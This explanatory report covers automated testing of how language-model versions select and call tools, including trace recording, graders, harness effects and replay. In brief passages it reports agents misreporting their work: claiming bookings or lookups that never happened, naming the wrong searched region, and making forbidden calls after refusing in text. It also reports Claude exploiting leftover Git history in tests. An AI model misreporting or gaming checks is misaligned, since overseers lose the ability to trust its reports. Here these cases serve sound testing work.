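# Repeatable Automated Testing of How Language Models Choose and Use Tools Across Model Versions

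## What is being tested when a language model uses tools?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. On its own it cannot check a calendar, read a company's database or send an email. Developers can make such tasks possible by connecting the model to tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model outputs a request, such as a search or a file edit. An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step.

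Two versions of one model can use the same tools differently. The newer one may search the web for something its predecessor answered from memory, or install a different database when a programmer asks for one. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists seven general-purpose models released to developers between September 3 and November 17, 2026. A business whose product depends on one of these models has to check whether each new one behaves the same way. Someone can do this by hand, typing in a few requests and watching what happens, or automate it with a pipeline of scripts that send identical prompts to each version, record every tool call and compare the records. Following a single request shows what such a comparison measures.

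### One request, start to finish

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked six models to do small office chores using ten simulated tools. One chore is to find an email from Acme Corp, look up Dave, and schedule a one-hour meeting for March 4 at 3pm. The last two steps can be done with two tools. `get_contact` looks up a person by name and returns an email address, phone number and company. `create_calendar_event` takes a title, date, time, duration and attendees, and adds the event to the calendar.

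The model receives only a tool description for each of these functions, not the code behind it. The description gives the function's name, a sentence or so of explanation, and the arguments with their types. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI's servers insert these descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. A tool therefore reaches the model only as text, and rewording that text changes the model's input.

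The program sends the model the request about Dave along with both descriptions. The model's reply is a tool call, a structured message with the name `get_contact` and the argument "Dave". Nobody has opened the address book yet. "The model never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models. The program reads the call, performs the lookup, and sends the conversation back with the result at the end. Now that Dave's address is in the text, the model can call `create_calendar_event`. The program makes the booking and returns a confirmation. This time the model replies in plain prose, without a call, and the loop stops. With invented values, the log looks like this:

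```
1. get_contact(name="Dave")
   -> email: dave@acme.example, company: Acme Corp
2. create_calendar_event(title="Meeting with Dave", date="2026-03-04",
   time="15:00", duration=60, attendees=["dave@acme.example"])
   -> created
3. final answer: one sentence confirming the booking
```

A single reply can also contain several calls. Some tools run outside the developer's program. With Anthropic's web search, the company's servers run the loop and may do several searches before the developer's program receives anything. The calls still appear in the response, but the tester can't substitute a simulated search with fixed results.

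A run is an attempt like this one, by one model at one test prompt from a clean start. Without the clean start, a meeting left over at 3pm from the previous attempt would change the task. A trace is the full ordered record of the run (messages, calls, arguments, results, final answer). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these a "trial" and a "transcript". Yagubyan defines a trace more narrowly, as a sequence of calls (c₁, …, cₖ) followed by a final response, where each call pairs a tool name with a set of arguments.

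A grader assigns a score or label based on the trace or the state of the environment after the run. It can be a fixed rule, a program, another model or a person. Checking the environment is useful because the model's final answer can be false. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's final message may report a reservation that is not in the database.

### Ability, tendency and handling

The simplest test is of ability, such as whether the model, given the two tools, puts Dave's meeting on the calendar at the right time. The tester knows the right answer, so the natural measure is the share of runs that succeed.

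Tendency comes in when more than one action would do. Suppose the model has two calendar services on offer and both can make the booking. Neither is wrong, so the number of interest is how often the model takes each. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, built a test of exactly this, with ten groups of five interchangeable tools and 100 requests per group. For a group of K tools, an even-handed model would take each one in 1/K of runs. Their measure of bias is the distance from that even split,

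δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|,

where Pᵢ is the share of runs in which the model picks tool i. With five tools, δ is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for a model that always takes the same one. Averaged over the groups, seven models (all since superseded) scored between 0.25 and 0.37, so a quarter to a third or more of their choices would have to move to another tool to even things out. Since any of the five tools could answer the request, a test of ability would have counted every one of those choices as a success.

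Whether a model calls a tool at all is also a tendency. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation, and it answers questions about stable knowledge directly. A developer can shift this boundary with one sentence in the system prompt, such as an instruction to investigate with the tools before responding.

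Tests can also examine how the model handles the tool it has chosen: which arguments it supplies, the order and number of its calls, and whether it needed them all. In Dave's case, the model might look him up twice, or list the day's events before booking. The extra listing could be wasteful or prudent, depending partly on the instructions. Yagubyan's system prompt, for example, included the line "Only call tools when necessary." Models that know how to call a tool can also differ in how they handle missing information. Anthropic reports that when a user asks for the weather without naming a place, its Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask, while its Sonnet models may fill in a guess such as New York.

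Task success, tool choice and the number of calls can change independently between versions. A new release might book Dave's meeting as reliably as the old one but tend to choose a different calendar service, or make five calls for a job that used to take two. A pass rate would not show either change.

### Two meanings of "tool choice"

Blankenstein and colleagues use "tool selection" to mean choosing a tool from a closed list. The tester writes the list, and the trace includes the name of each function the model calls, so a script can count how often the model calls each one.

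Other researchers use "tool" in a looser sense. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four starter projects with 100 open-ended prompts. The prompts covered 20 kinds of software, from payments to testing, and none named a product. One reads "i need a database, what should i use". Here, a "tool" is the outside product that the agent recommends or installs, such as PostgreSQL for a database or Stripe for payments. The rest of this report calls such a product a "software pick" to distinguish it from a tool in the sense of a callable function.

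An agent's choice of software is harder to record because the options aren't fixed in advance. The agent may choose any product in its training data, or none. In 252 of 2,073 classifiable responses, about 12%, Claude Code's main pick was to build its own solution. The trace also has no labelled field for the pick, so Ong and Vikati had further instances of Claude Code read each of the 2,430 responses and extract the main recommendation. This worked for 85% of them. In the rest, the agent had often asked a question or requested permission before going ahead. The extracted picks were sometimes nearly unanimous. For automatically testing and releasing code, 152 of 162 picks were GitHub Actions. Ong and Vikati point out that such results show which products the agent tends to pick, not which are better, since a product may lead because of its quality or because it appears more often in the training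 data.

A coding agent's trace can record both kinds of tool choice. To install a database, the agent calls one tool to run a shell command and another to edit a configuration file. Two model versions may make the same sequence of calls, a command followed by two edits, and end with PostgreSQL in one project and SQLite in the other. A comparison of versions should include both the calls and the software picked, because a pipeline that logs only tool names will miss that change, and one that logs only the pick will miss a new version that gets to the same database by a longer or riskier route.

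`tool_choice` is also the name of a setting in the software interfaces that developers use to access these models. On "auto", the model may call a tool or not; other values require a call or prevent one. A tester studying the model's tendencies has to leave the setting on "auto", because a forced call doesn't show whether the model would have chosen to make it.

### The model and its harness

The program that looked Dave up and made the booking is the agent harness, the software around the model that supplies its system prompt and tools and carries out its calls. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. In machine learning, "harness" also has an older meaning, the suite of scripts that runs an evaluation, which this report calls the pipeline.

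*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six jobs for a harness. It converts raw results into something the model can read, and selects which instructions and history go into each request. It decides when to retry and when to stop. It also translates the model's calls into real operations, saves memory between steps, and enforces permissions and budgets. Any of these could alter Dave's booking. For example, if the lookup returns an error, one harness may send the error back to the model so that it can try again, while another may end the run.

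The harness affected scores less than the model did in *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), which ran five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores and the harness for 12%. Another 12% came from the interaction of the two, meaning that some harnesses suited some models better than others. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs of the same model and harness.

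The model matters most in that collection, but the shares of variance depend on how different the models are. On tasks that required finding a fact in a long patient history, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were compared, and 1.45 times as much when only three were. The five models came from different developers. Successive versions of one model may well be more alike, in which case changing the harness between tests could easily outweigh the effect of changing the version.

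One experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how a problem caused by the harness can look like a fault in the model. They hid the tools behind a search function, so the model had to find a tool first and then run it through a general-purpose function named `tool_call`. In 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, Qwen3.6 found the tools but then called them directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. Scores did not change, but the model used three times as many tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for. Someone reading only those traces might conclude that Qwen3.6 is bad at calling tools, but the problem went away when the same tools were listed openly.

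Anthropic therefore describes a test of an agent as a test of "the harness and the model working together". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues for giving the harness its own version number, since agents are gaining the ability to modify their harnesses as they work. Vendors have also begun to sell the model and harness as a unit. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of several models, each with a harness for clinical questions, under names like gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare that look like model names.

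Writing a bare loop does not fully remove the problem, because Anthropic's servers add a hidden system prompt that enables tool use whenever a developer supplies tools. With tool choice set to auto, that prompt is 675 tokens long for Claude Opus 4.7 and 290 for its successor, Opus 4.8.

### Which version, and what counts as worse

Testers comparing versions also need to know which versions they tested. A snapshot is a model name meant to point to one frozen version, while an alias is a name that the provider may later point to a different version. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is itself a snapshot.

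OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias in this sense, although the company's changelog calls it a snapshot. OpenAI repointed it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A team that tested `chat-latest` in September and again in December would have traces from two different models under the same name. The same can happen inside a harness. Anthropic warns administrators that the short names "sonnet", "opus" and "haiku" in Claude Code resolve to the latest version unless somebody pins them. Pinning a snapshot fixes only the model, and the provider can still change the request routing, safety filters and sampling software around it.

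A tester comparing traces from two known versions is usually looking for regressions, which are things the earlier version did acceptably and the later one does worse. Anthropic recommends keeping a separate set of regression tests, made up of tasks the agent already handles, with a pass rate close to 100% so that any drop is easy to see. Tests that were hard for the agent at first can move into this set once it passes them reliably.

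Many differences between model versions are not regressions. The product has got worse if the new version invents Dave's email address when the old one looked it up, but a change from "Meeting with Dave" to "Meeting: Dave" doesn't matter. Switching from one adequate calendar service to another falls somewhere in between, and only a person who knows why the first service was used can judge whether the change is a regression.

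## What does automated testing add to manual testing, and what does it miss?

People usually find out how a new model differs from the old one by trying it. They type a few familiar requests into a chat window or a coding agent, read the answers, perhaps compare two side by side, and form an opinion. Developers call this vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, and found that 82% had done it, most often with tasks from their own work. The survey also suggests a reason, since 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores on standard tests implied.

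Companies often work the same way. The survey in *AlphaEval* (2026) covered 27 AI product companies linked to one startup accelerator. Nine relied solely on inspecting a small set of sample cases by hand, and three had a structured test set with an automated pipeline. Seventeen companies reported low confidence that a new version was better after a model update or prompt change, and two reported none.

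Some of this is due to habit or lack of time, but some tasks are hard to check automatically. In 15 of the 20 case studies of agents in real use in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the team had no fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs. Developers can check a coding agent's work by running tests, but a mistake by an agent that handles insurance may come to light only months later, as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

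### Repeating a test by hand and by script

A tester who types the request to schedule a meeting with Dave into the old model and then the new one may see the new one book the meeting without looking up Dave's address. One attempt can't show whether the new model skips the lookup half the time or one time in fifty. Repeating the test by hand is slow, and the repeats are rarely identical, because the tester rephrases the request or forgets to delete the last meeting. An automated pipeline sends a fixed prompt, identical for every run and model, and restores the calendar before each run, so the tester can run fifty attempts with no more effort than one.

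Automated testing takes more work at the start. Someone has to write the tasks, build the environment and decide what counts as success, then keep all of it up to date. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that customers take a long time to build high-quality tests, and that this holds them back more than any lack of software.

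Once the tests exist, testing another model takes mainly computing time. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a system at Descript, a video-editing company, that replays real users' projects and reports quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours for each model change. According to Anthropic, teams with automated tests can upgrade to a new model in days, while those without face weeks of testing. Anthropic gives no data for that estimate and has an interest in quick upgrades, but it is plausible that automated tests make upgrades faster.

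Manual testing also leaves room for hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that you would have judged it that way all along. A tester who has heard that the new model is better may see an extra search as careful when the new model runs it and wasteful when the old model does. Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing partly by the tester's freedom to choose both the prompts and the standard for judging the answers.

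One experiment shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. A model rewrote 100 standard programming problems to suit different kinds of user, and other models judged the answers from each user's point of view. With the original wording, GPT-5.1 beat the weaker GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons judged from a beginner's point of view. It won 6% after neutral rewording and 77% after the problems were rewritten for a beginner. The exact figures are uncertain because a small check of the judges against human opinion was inconclusive for the rewritten prompts, but two honest testers using different wordings could easily have picked opposite winners.

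An automated testing pipeline requires the tester to write down the prompts and pass criteria before the new model answers. This keeps the criteria the same for every answer, though they may still be poor.

People are better than scripts at noticing behavior that nobody planned for. If the new model books the meeting correctly but also sends Dave three emails about it, a person watching would see the emails at once. A script that checks only the calendar would record a pass. The trace would include the emails, but they would go unnoticed unless a grader counted them or someone read the trace.

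### When teams outgrow manual testing

Anthropic reports in its January 2026 guide to agent evaluation, which draws on its own products and its customers', that teams get surprisingly far with intuition, manual checks and "dogfooding" (using their own product every day). Problems start once the agent is in production and growing. Users report that it feels worse since the last change, and the team can only guess at a cause, try a fix and hope that nothing else has broken. Claude Code's developers went through this too, first relying on feedback from employees and users, then adding tests for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and later for harder ones such as over-engineering.

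The guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, taken from real failures and from the checks the team already does by hand. Early on, this many can be enough because each change to the agent tends to have a large effect. Testing a mature agent requires more and harder tasks to detect smaller effects.

The guide's main example of the move is Descript, which wanted its editing agent to avoid breaking things, do what the user asked and do it well. At first, people graded the results. Now models grade them using criteria the product team wrote, and people periodically check the grades against their own judgment. This mixture seems normal. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, every case-study team that used a model as a grader also kept human review. On some teams, the grader gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the answers with low confidence scores and a random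 sample of the rest.

Descript runs two test suites, one for quality and one for regressions. A suite that measures new ability should contain tasks the agent mostly fails, to leave room for improvement. A perfect score on a regression suite means only that the tested behaviors still work. Confusing the two kinds of suite can hide progress. Qodo, a code-review startup, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests were short and the model had improved on longer, more complex tasks.

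For tool use, a regression suite also has to include cases where the model should not use the tool. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chat product, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, a new version that searched for everything would pass every test. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests.

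### A small comparison by hand

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, compared seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, mostly by hand. They wrote 25 programming prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output such as JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. They ran each prompt three to five times per model through Claude's web interface, for a total of 525 to 875 responses. They extracted the code, tested it automatically where feasible, and inspected it for formatting and adherence to instructions. Each additional model would have added 75 to 125 responses to collect and check.

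The database and authentication code was mostly stable across models, but the JSON tasks varied more. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error the code raised. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON for security reasons. Such changes can break software that expects the old format, even when a person would find the new answer sensible.

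In the most striking result, a database function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 but failed the one for safe encoding the next day, with no change of model version. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but chance could explain the failure just as well. They also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and a prompt that fails one time in five will still pass five times in a row about a third of the time.

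The web interface makes the cause harder to identify because it shows a model name but no exact version and gives no control over the settings. Some of the comparisons are also between small and large models, which would be expected to behave differently. Chishti and colleagues, who call the work exploratory, list the changes without failure rates. They acknowledge that they wrote the prompts around failures they anticipated and set the thresholds by intuition. The study is decent evidence that a few dozen targeted prompts can reveal changes that an overall score would hide, but it can't show how common those changes are. It also examined the code that the models wrote, not the tools they called.

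### What Anthropic's tests missed in 2026

The opposite happened with Claude Code, where Anthropic's extensive automated tests missed problems that users noticed. Users began complaining in early March 2026 that the product had got worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives first attributed the trouble to changes the company had already announced, which were meant to reduce delays and token use. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in its products. The API was unaffected, so a pipeline that tested the models through it, with its own harness, would have missed the problems.

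On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks, which the company considered a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. The tests had detected the loss of intelligence in this case, but they couldn't measure how much users would mind it.

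The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour of inactivity by deleting the model's older reasoning once, but the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' daily use of the product had all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on April 10. Many fixed-prompt pipelines would have missed it too, because a scripted run usually starts a new session and continues without a pause, and this bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

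On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores vary by chance. A small drop on one test out of many would be weak evidence on its own, but the drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

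Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to the trade publication LeadDev, she concluded that Claude had moved from a "research-first" style, reading files before acting, to an "edit-first" style. The news site Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of file reads before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.

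Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that locally stored transcripts can omit the model's thinking, and that this had probably influenced the analysis. His objection affects Laurenzo's conclusions about thinking more than her count of file reads. A bigger problem is that her sessions were everyday work, not fixed prompts, so some of the drop may have come from a change in tasks. Anthropic's post-mortem does not address her figures. Even so, a program that counted calls in ordinary traces produced a specific, checkable claim about tool use when most complaints were about how the product felt.

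Anthropic had a similar problem the year before, when three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company admitted that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result counts a recovered mistake as a pass, but comparing traces might show the failed call and the retry.

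User reports are a slow and noisy way to detect problems, however. In both years, Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In 2026, the symptoms also varied with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The last fix came 47 days after the first change.

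The company promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also said more employees would use the exact public build instead of an internal version, and that any change that might reduce intelligence would go through a trial period and a gradual release. By July, Wu told Willison, the team was ranking users' complaints and writing tests for them one by one. One test covered Claude's habit of stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Wu said of the testing, "It's not 100% coverage."

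### Dividing the work

Manual and automated testing find different problems, and the findings of each can be used in the other. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) describes a procedure for testing products such as clinical research systems. People, sometimes with automated help, look for new ways to make the system fail. The team turns some of these failures into reproducible tests and adds them to a frozen suite, which runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Experts then decide whether to accept the new version. Zhou based the procedure on existing research and experience with one product, not on an experiment, but Anthropic's guide recommends much the same cycle. The idle-session bug shows how this cycle would work for tool use. Once users had reported the odd tool choices and engineers had found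 the cause, a script could simulate an hour's pause in the middle of a task and check whether the model repeated calls it had already made.

Some judgments remain hard to automate. Thariq Shihipar, Wu's colleague, told Willison that the tool Claude uses to ask users questions was difficult to evaluate, partly because how often Claude should ask is a matter of preference. The team relied mainly on employees' experience of using it.

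People also need to read a sample of the traces that the pipeline records, because the tests can be wrong. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce research results. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader was rejecting answers such as 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous. The score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness. On another benchmark, the same model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.

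Either fault could look like a regression when versions are compared. A new model that rounds its answers, or finds a better route than its predecessor, would score lower without being worse. Correcting the grading rule brings back some of the risk of hindsight bias, because the tester changes the criteria after seeing the results. Regrading the old version's stored traces under the corrected rule at least treats both versions alike. If the harness has changed as well, the tester has to run both versions again.

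Reading takes time, and reviewers get tired and disagree, so Anthropic suggests reading a sample every week. The sample should include passes as well as failures, since the three emails to Dave would be in a run that passed. Removing the model's name from each trace also helps, so that the reader doesn't know which version is supposed to be better.

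## How is a fixed-prompt pipeline built and what does it record?

The core of a pipeline is a loop short enough to fit on a page. Kundel and Chua (2026), in *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, break each test into a prompt, a captured run, a small set of checks and a score that testers can compare over time. With two model versions and N runs of each prompt, it looks like this:

```
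freeze prompts, tool descriptions, settings, harness version

for model in [old, new]:
    for prompt in prompts:
        repeat N times:
            env   = restore(start_state)
            trace = run_agent(model, prompt, tools, settings, env)
            save(trace, final_state(env))

for each saved run:
    calls  = extract_calls(trace)      # tool names, arguments, errors
    scores = grade(calls, trace, final_state)

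compare(scores of new, stored scores of old)
```

Running and grading are separate loops, so testers can correct a grader and rescore old traces without paying for new runs. They can also test the run loop before using any model by substituting scripted replies for the model's, a technique described in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026). If a scripted reply calls `get_contact` once and the record shows no call, the bug is in the pipeline.

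### Writing and freezing the prompts

A prompt that tests tool choice shouldn't name the tool. "Use get_contact to find Dave's email" tests whether the model follows an instruction, while "Set up an hour with Dave on March 4 at 3pm" leaves the choice of tools to the model.

Kundel and Chua use a fixed set of prompts to test skills, which are packaged instructions that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can load when a task seems to need them. Their sample set for a skill that builds a small demo app has four prompts. One names the skill, one describes the job without naming it, and one adds some unrelated context. The last is a request to style an existing app, a similar task for which the agent should not use the skill. The prompt that names the skill is a control, because an agent that can't use the skill even when told to probably has a setup problem. They consider 10 to 20 prompts enough to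 start with for a single skill.

The tester then freezes everything that could affect the model's choice: the prompts, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the model snapshot, the settings and the harness version. The set of tools has to stay the same too, because a model that has only a search tool will look as though it prefers searching. Google's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, written for contributors to its coding agent Gemini CLI, forbids tests that restrict the agent to a shorter list of tools.

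Some settings can't be the same for every model. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 22 models the same tasks and tool descriptions, set the temperature (which controls randomness) to zero, and fixed the random seed where the provider allowed it, which Anthropic did not. *MCPEval* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) had to leave OpenAI's o3 and o4 models at their default temperature because the interface didn't support any other value. When settings differ, the pipeline should at least record which ones each model ran with.

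### Starting from a clean state

In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the Git history (the log of changes to a project) left over from earlier attempts at the same task. Earlier runs can also lower scores by using up a machine's memory, which may cause several later runs to fail together for a reason unrelated to the model. Both problems are worse when comparing versions, because the model tested second is affected by whatever the first one left behind.

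For the meeting with Dave, a clean start means restoring the calendar, contacts and mailbox from a saved copy. Coding tasks need more care because the project folder may contain the answers. For each task, a script in an Anthropic training course checks out the project as it stood just before a person did the same task. It deletes the folder of tests so that the agent doesn't see the checks used to grade it, then copies in the agent configuration under test. After the run, the script grades the result with a copy of the checks saved before any run started, then deletes the working folder.

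### Why the model's own words are not enough

Two of the small models Soni tested, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no valid calls on tasks that required a tool. Several of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible figures. Anyone reading only the answers would have thought the models had looked the figures up.

The text can also misreport a call that did happen. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent at Oracle that investigates cloud failures. The agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that a model can refuse a request in its text and still make the forbidden call.

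The record should therefore come from the software that carries out the calls. Vispute and Kadam collect it at three points. A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response, a second logger records shell commands, and a third records changes to files. The agent can't edit these logs. A script then compares them with the agent's account to check for calls the agent invented or left out. If an agent has only a calendar and an address book, every call goes through the harness, and the first log is enough. Coding agents need all three, because one shell command can start programs that the harness doesn't detect.

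### One record

A stored run of the Dave task might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "run_id": "book-dave/new/017",
  "prompt_id": "book-dave-v1",
  "model_requested": "model-b-2026-11-17",
  "model_reported": "model-b-2026-11-17",
  "settings": {"tool_choice": "auto", "max_tokens": 1024},
  "tool_descriptions_hash": "9f2c41",
  "system_prompt_hash": "b07e13",
  "harness_version": "3.4.0",
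  "start_state": "office-v2",
  "started_at": "2026-12-01T09:14:03Z",
  "calls": [
    {"tool": "get_contact", "arguments": {"name": "Dave"},
     "result": {"email": "dave@acme.example"},
     "error": null, "ms": 41},
    {"tool": "create_calendar_event",
     "arguments": {"title": "Meeting with Dave",
       "date": "2026-03-04", "time": "3pm", "duration": 60,
       "attendees": ["dave@acme.example"]},
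     "result": null, "error": "time must be HH:MM", "ms": 12},
    {"tool": "create_calendar_event",
     "arguments": {"title": "Meeting with Dave",
       "date": "2026-03-04", "time": "15:00", "duration": 60,
       "attendees": ["dave@acme.example"]},
     "result": {"event_id": 1}, "error": null, "ms": 15}
  ],
  "final_answer": "Your meeting with Dave is booked.",
  "final_state": {"events_added": 1, "emails_sent": 0},
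  "tokens": {"input": 2310, "output": 188},
  "seconds": 6.8,
  "raw_responses": "book-dave/new/017.raw"
}
```

The hashes are short codes computed from the full text of the system prompt and the tool descriptions. If someone changes even a comma in a description, the hash changes, and a script can block comparisons between runs from before and after the edit.

From this record, the extraction step would produce the sequence `get_contact`, `create_calendar_event`, `create_calendar_event`, along with the arguments and one error. The final answer and the calendar look correct, and only the list of calls shows that the model first sent the time in the wrong format. If the old version never did that, the tester has found a difference between the versions.

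The pipeline needs to record the result of each call as well as the call itself. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores each call as a name, arguments and a result, and links two calls when the result of one supplies an argument for the other. In our example, Dave's address links the lookup to the booking. Without the stored result, a tester couldn't tell whether the model had used the address it found or made one up. Simple text matching finds too many false links, since the same date may appear in two places by coincidence. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model check each link.

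Token counts and times can reveal changes that don't affect the outcome. Kundel and Chua count the commands in each trace to catch an agent that has started repeating itself.

The pipeline keeps raw responses so that testers can check whether an apparent model failure came from the pipeline itself. Soni couldn't rule out that Mistral-7B had tried to call tools and the software that extracts calls had missed them, so Soni left the model out of the main ranking. A tester who had kept only the extracted calls would have counted Mistral-7B as a model that never uses tools. Soni excluded another model altogether because a formatting mismatch had garbled its output.

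Keeping the whole trace also allows several kinds of check on the same run. In *AgentTrustCI*, Gupta (2026) planted 30 faults in 55 invented business cases. There were ten faults of each kind: using a forbidden tool, giving an answer that the tool's output didn't support, and skipping a required step. Each check caught only the ten faults of its own kind. Gupta designed the cases that way, so the results don't show how common such faults are, but they illustrate why recording only the tool names is not enough.

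### Live, simulated and recorded tools

When the model calls a tool, the pipeline has to return a result. A live service is the most realistic source, since it includes quirks that its documentation leaves out. However, testing a live email tool sends real email, and *ClawsBench* (2026) gives the risk of irreversible mistakes as one reason to avoid live services. *MultiVerse* (2026) uses simulated services because changes in live ones between runs would make scores incomparable over time. If the old model searched the web in September and the new one in December, they got different pages. That may not matter when the tester only wants to know whether the model searched, but it does once the results influence the next call.

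The simplest simulated tool is a function that always returns the same output, so the tester controls what the model sees. In 750 of Soni's 1,000 tasks, the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, such as a different share price. A model that answers with the remembered price has ignored the tool. If the tool returned the true price, the tester couldn't tell whether the model had used the tool's output or its own memory.

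Fixed tool outputs don't work when one call should affect the next. If the model books Dave's meeting and then lists the day's events to check, a tool that always returns an empty calendar will make the booking appear to have failed, and the model may book it again. *ClawsBench* gives each of its five simulated services, which include Gmail, Calendar and Slack, a database that the agent's calls update. Its developers compared the simulations with responses captured from real accounts, fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services. A tester who skips that comparison may end up measuring how well each model handles errors in the simulation.

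Even careful simulations are incomplete. *MultiVerse* simulates Google Docs but supports 5 of the 40 kinds of edit in one of the service's main functions. No task requires the other 35, so the scores are fair for those tasks, but the test can't record whether a new model would prefer one of the missing edits.

The third option is to record real results once and replay them. This preserves the oddities of real data and gives every version the same results for the same calls. Vispute and Kadam propose replay for testing a new model or prompt on past incidents, because the agent can investigate an old database failure without touching a live database.

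### Cut-point replay

A developer can also change one part of a recorded run and keep the rest as it was. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) calls this cut-point replay, and it can be used to test a fix for a recorded failure. In one of the paper's six recorded failures, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000.

1. During the original run, Chronicle saves the input and output at every point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides where to go next. It also saves the model version and settings. The stock sale leaves three entries: `agent[1]`, in which the model orders 1,000 shares; `place_order[1]`, in which the tool executes the order; and `agent[2]`, the model's closing reply.
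2. The developer adds a limit on the value of an order to the tool's code and chooses which entries to run again. Chronicle supplies `agent[1]` from the record, so the bad order arrives exactly as before, with no call to the model.
3. `place_order[1]` runs live, with the new code, on that order. `agent[2]` runs live after it.
4. A check looks at whether the tool blocked the order. It fails with the old code and passes with the new.

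Replaying every entry can't test the fix, because the replay returns the recorded output of `place_order`, a completed sale, whether or not the new limit exists. In all six cases, full replay failed both the faulty and the repaired code, while cut-point replay failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code.

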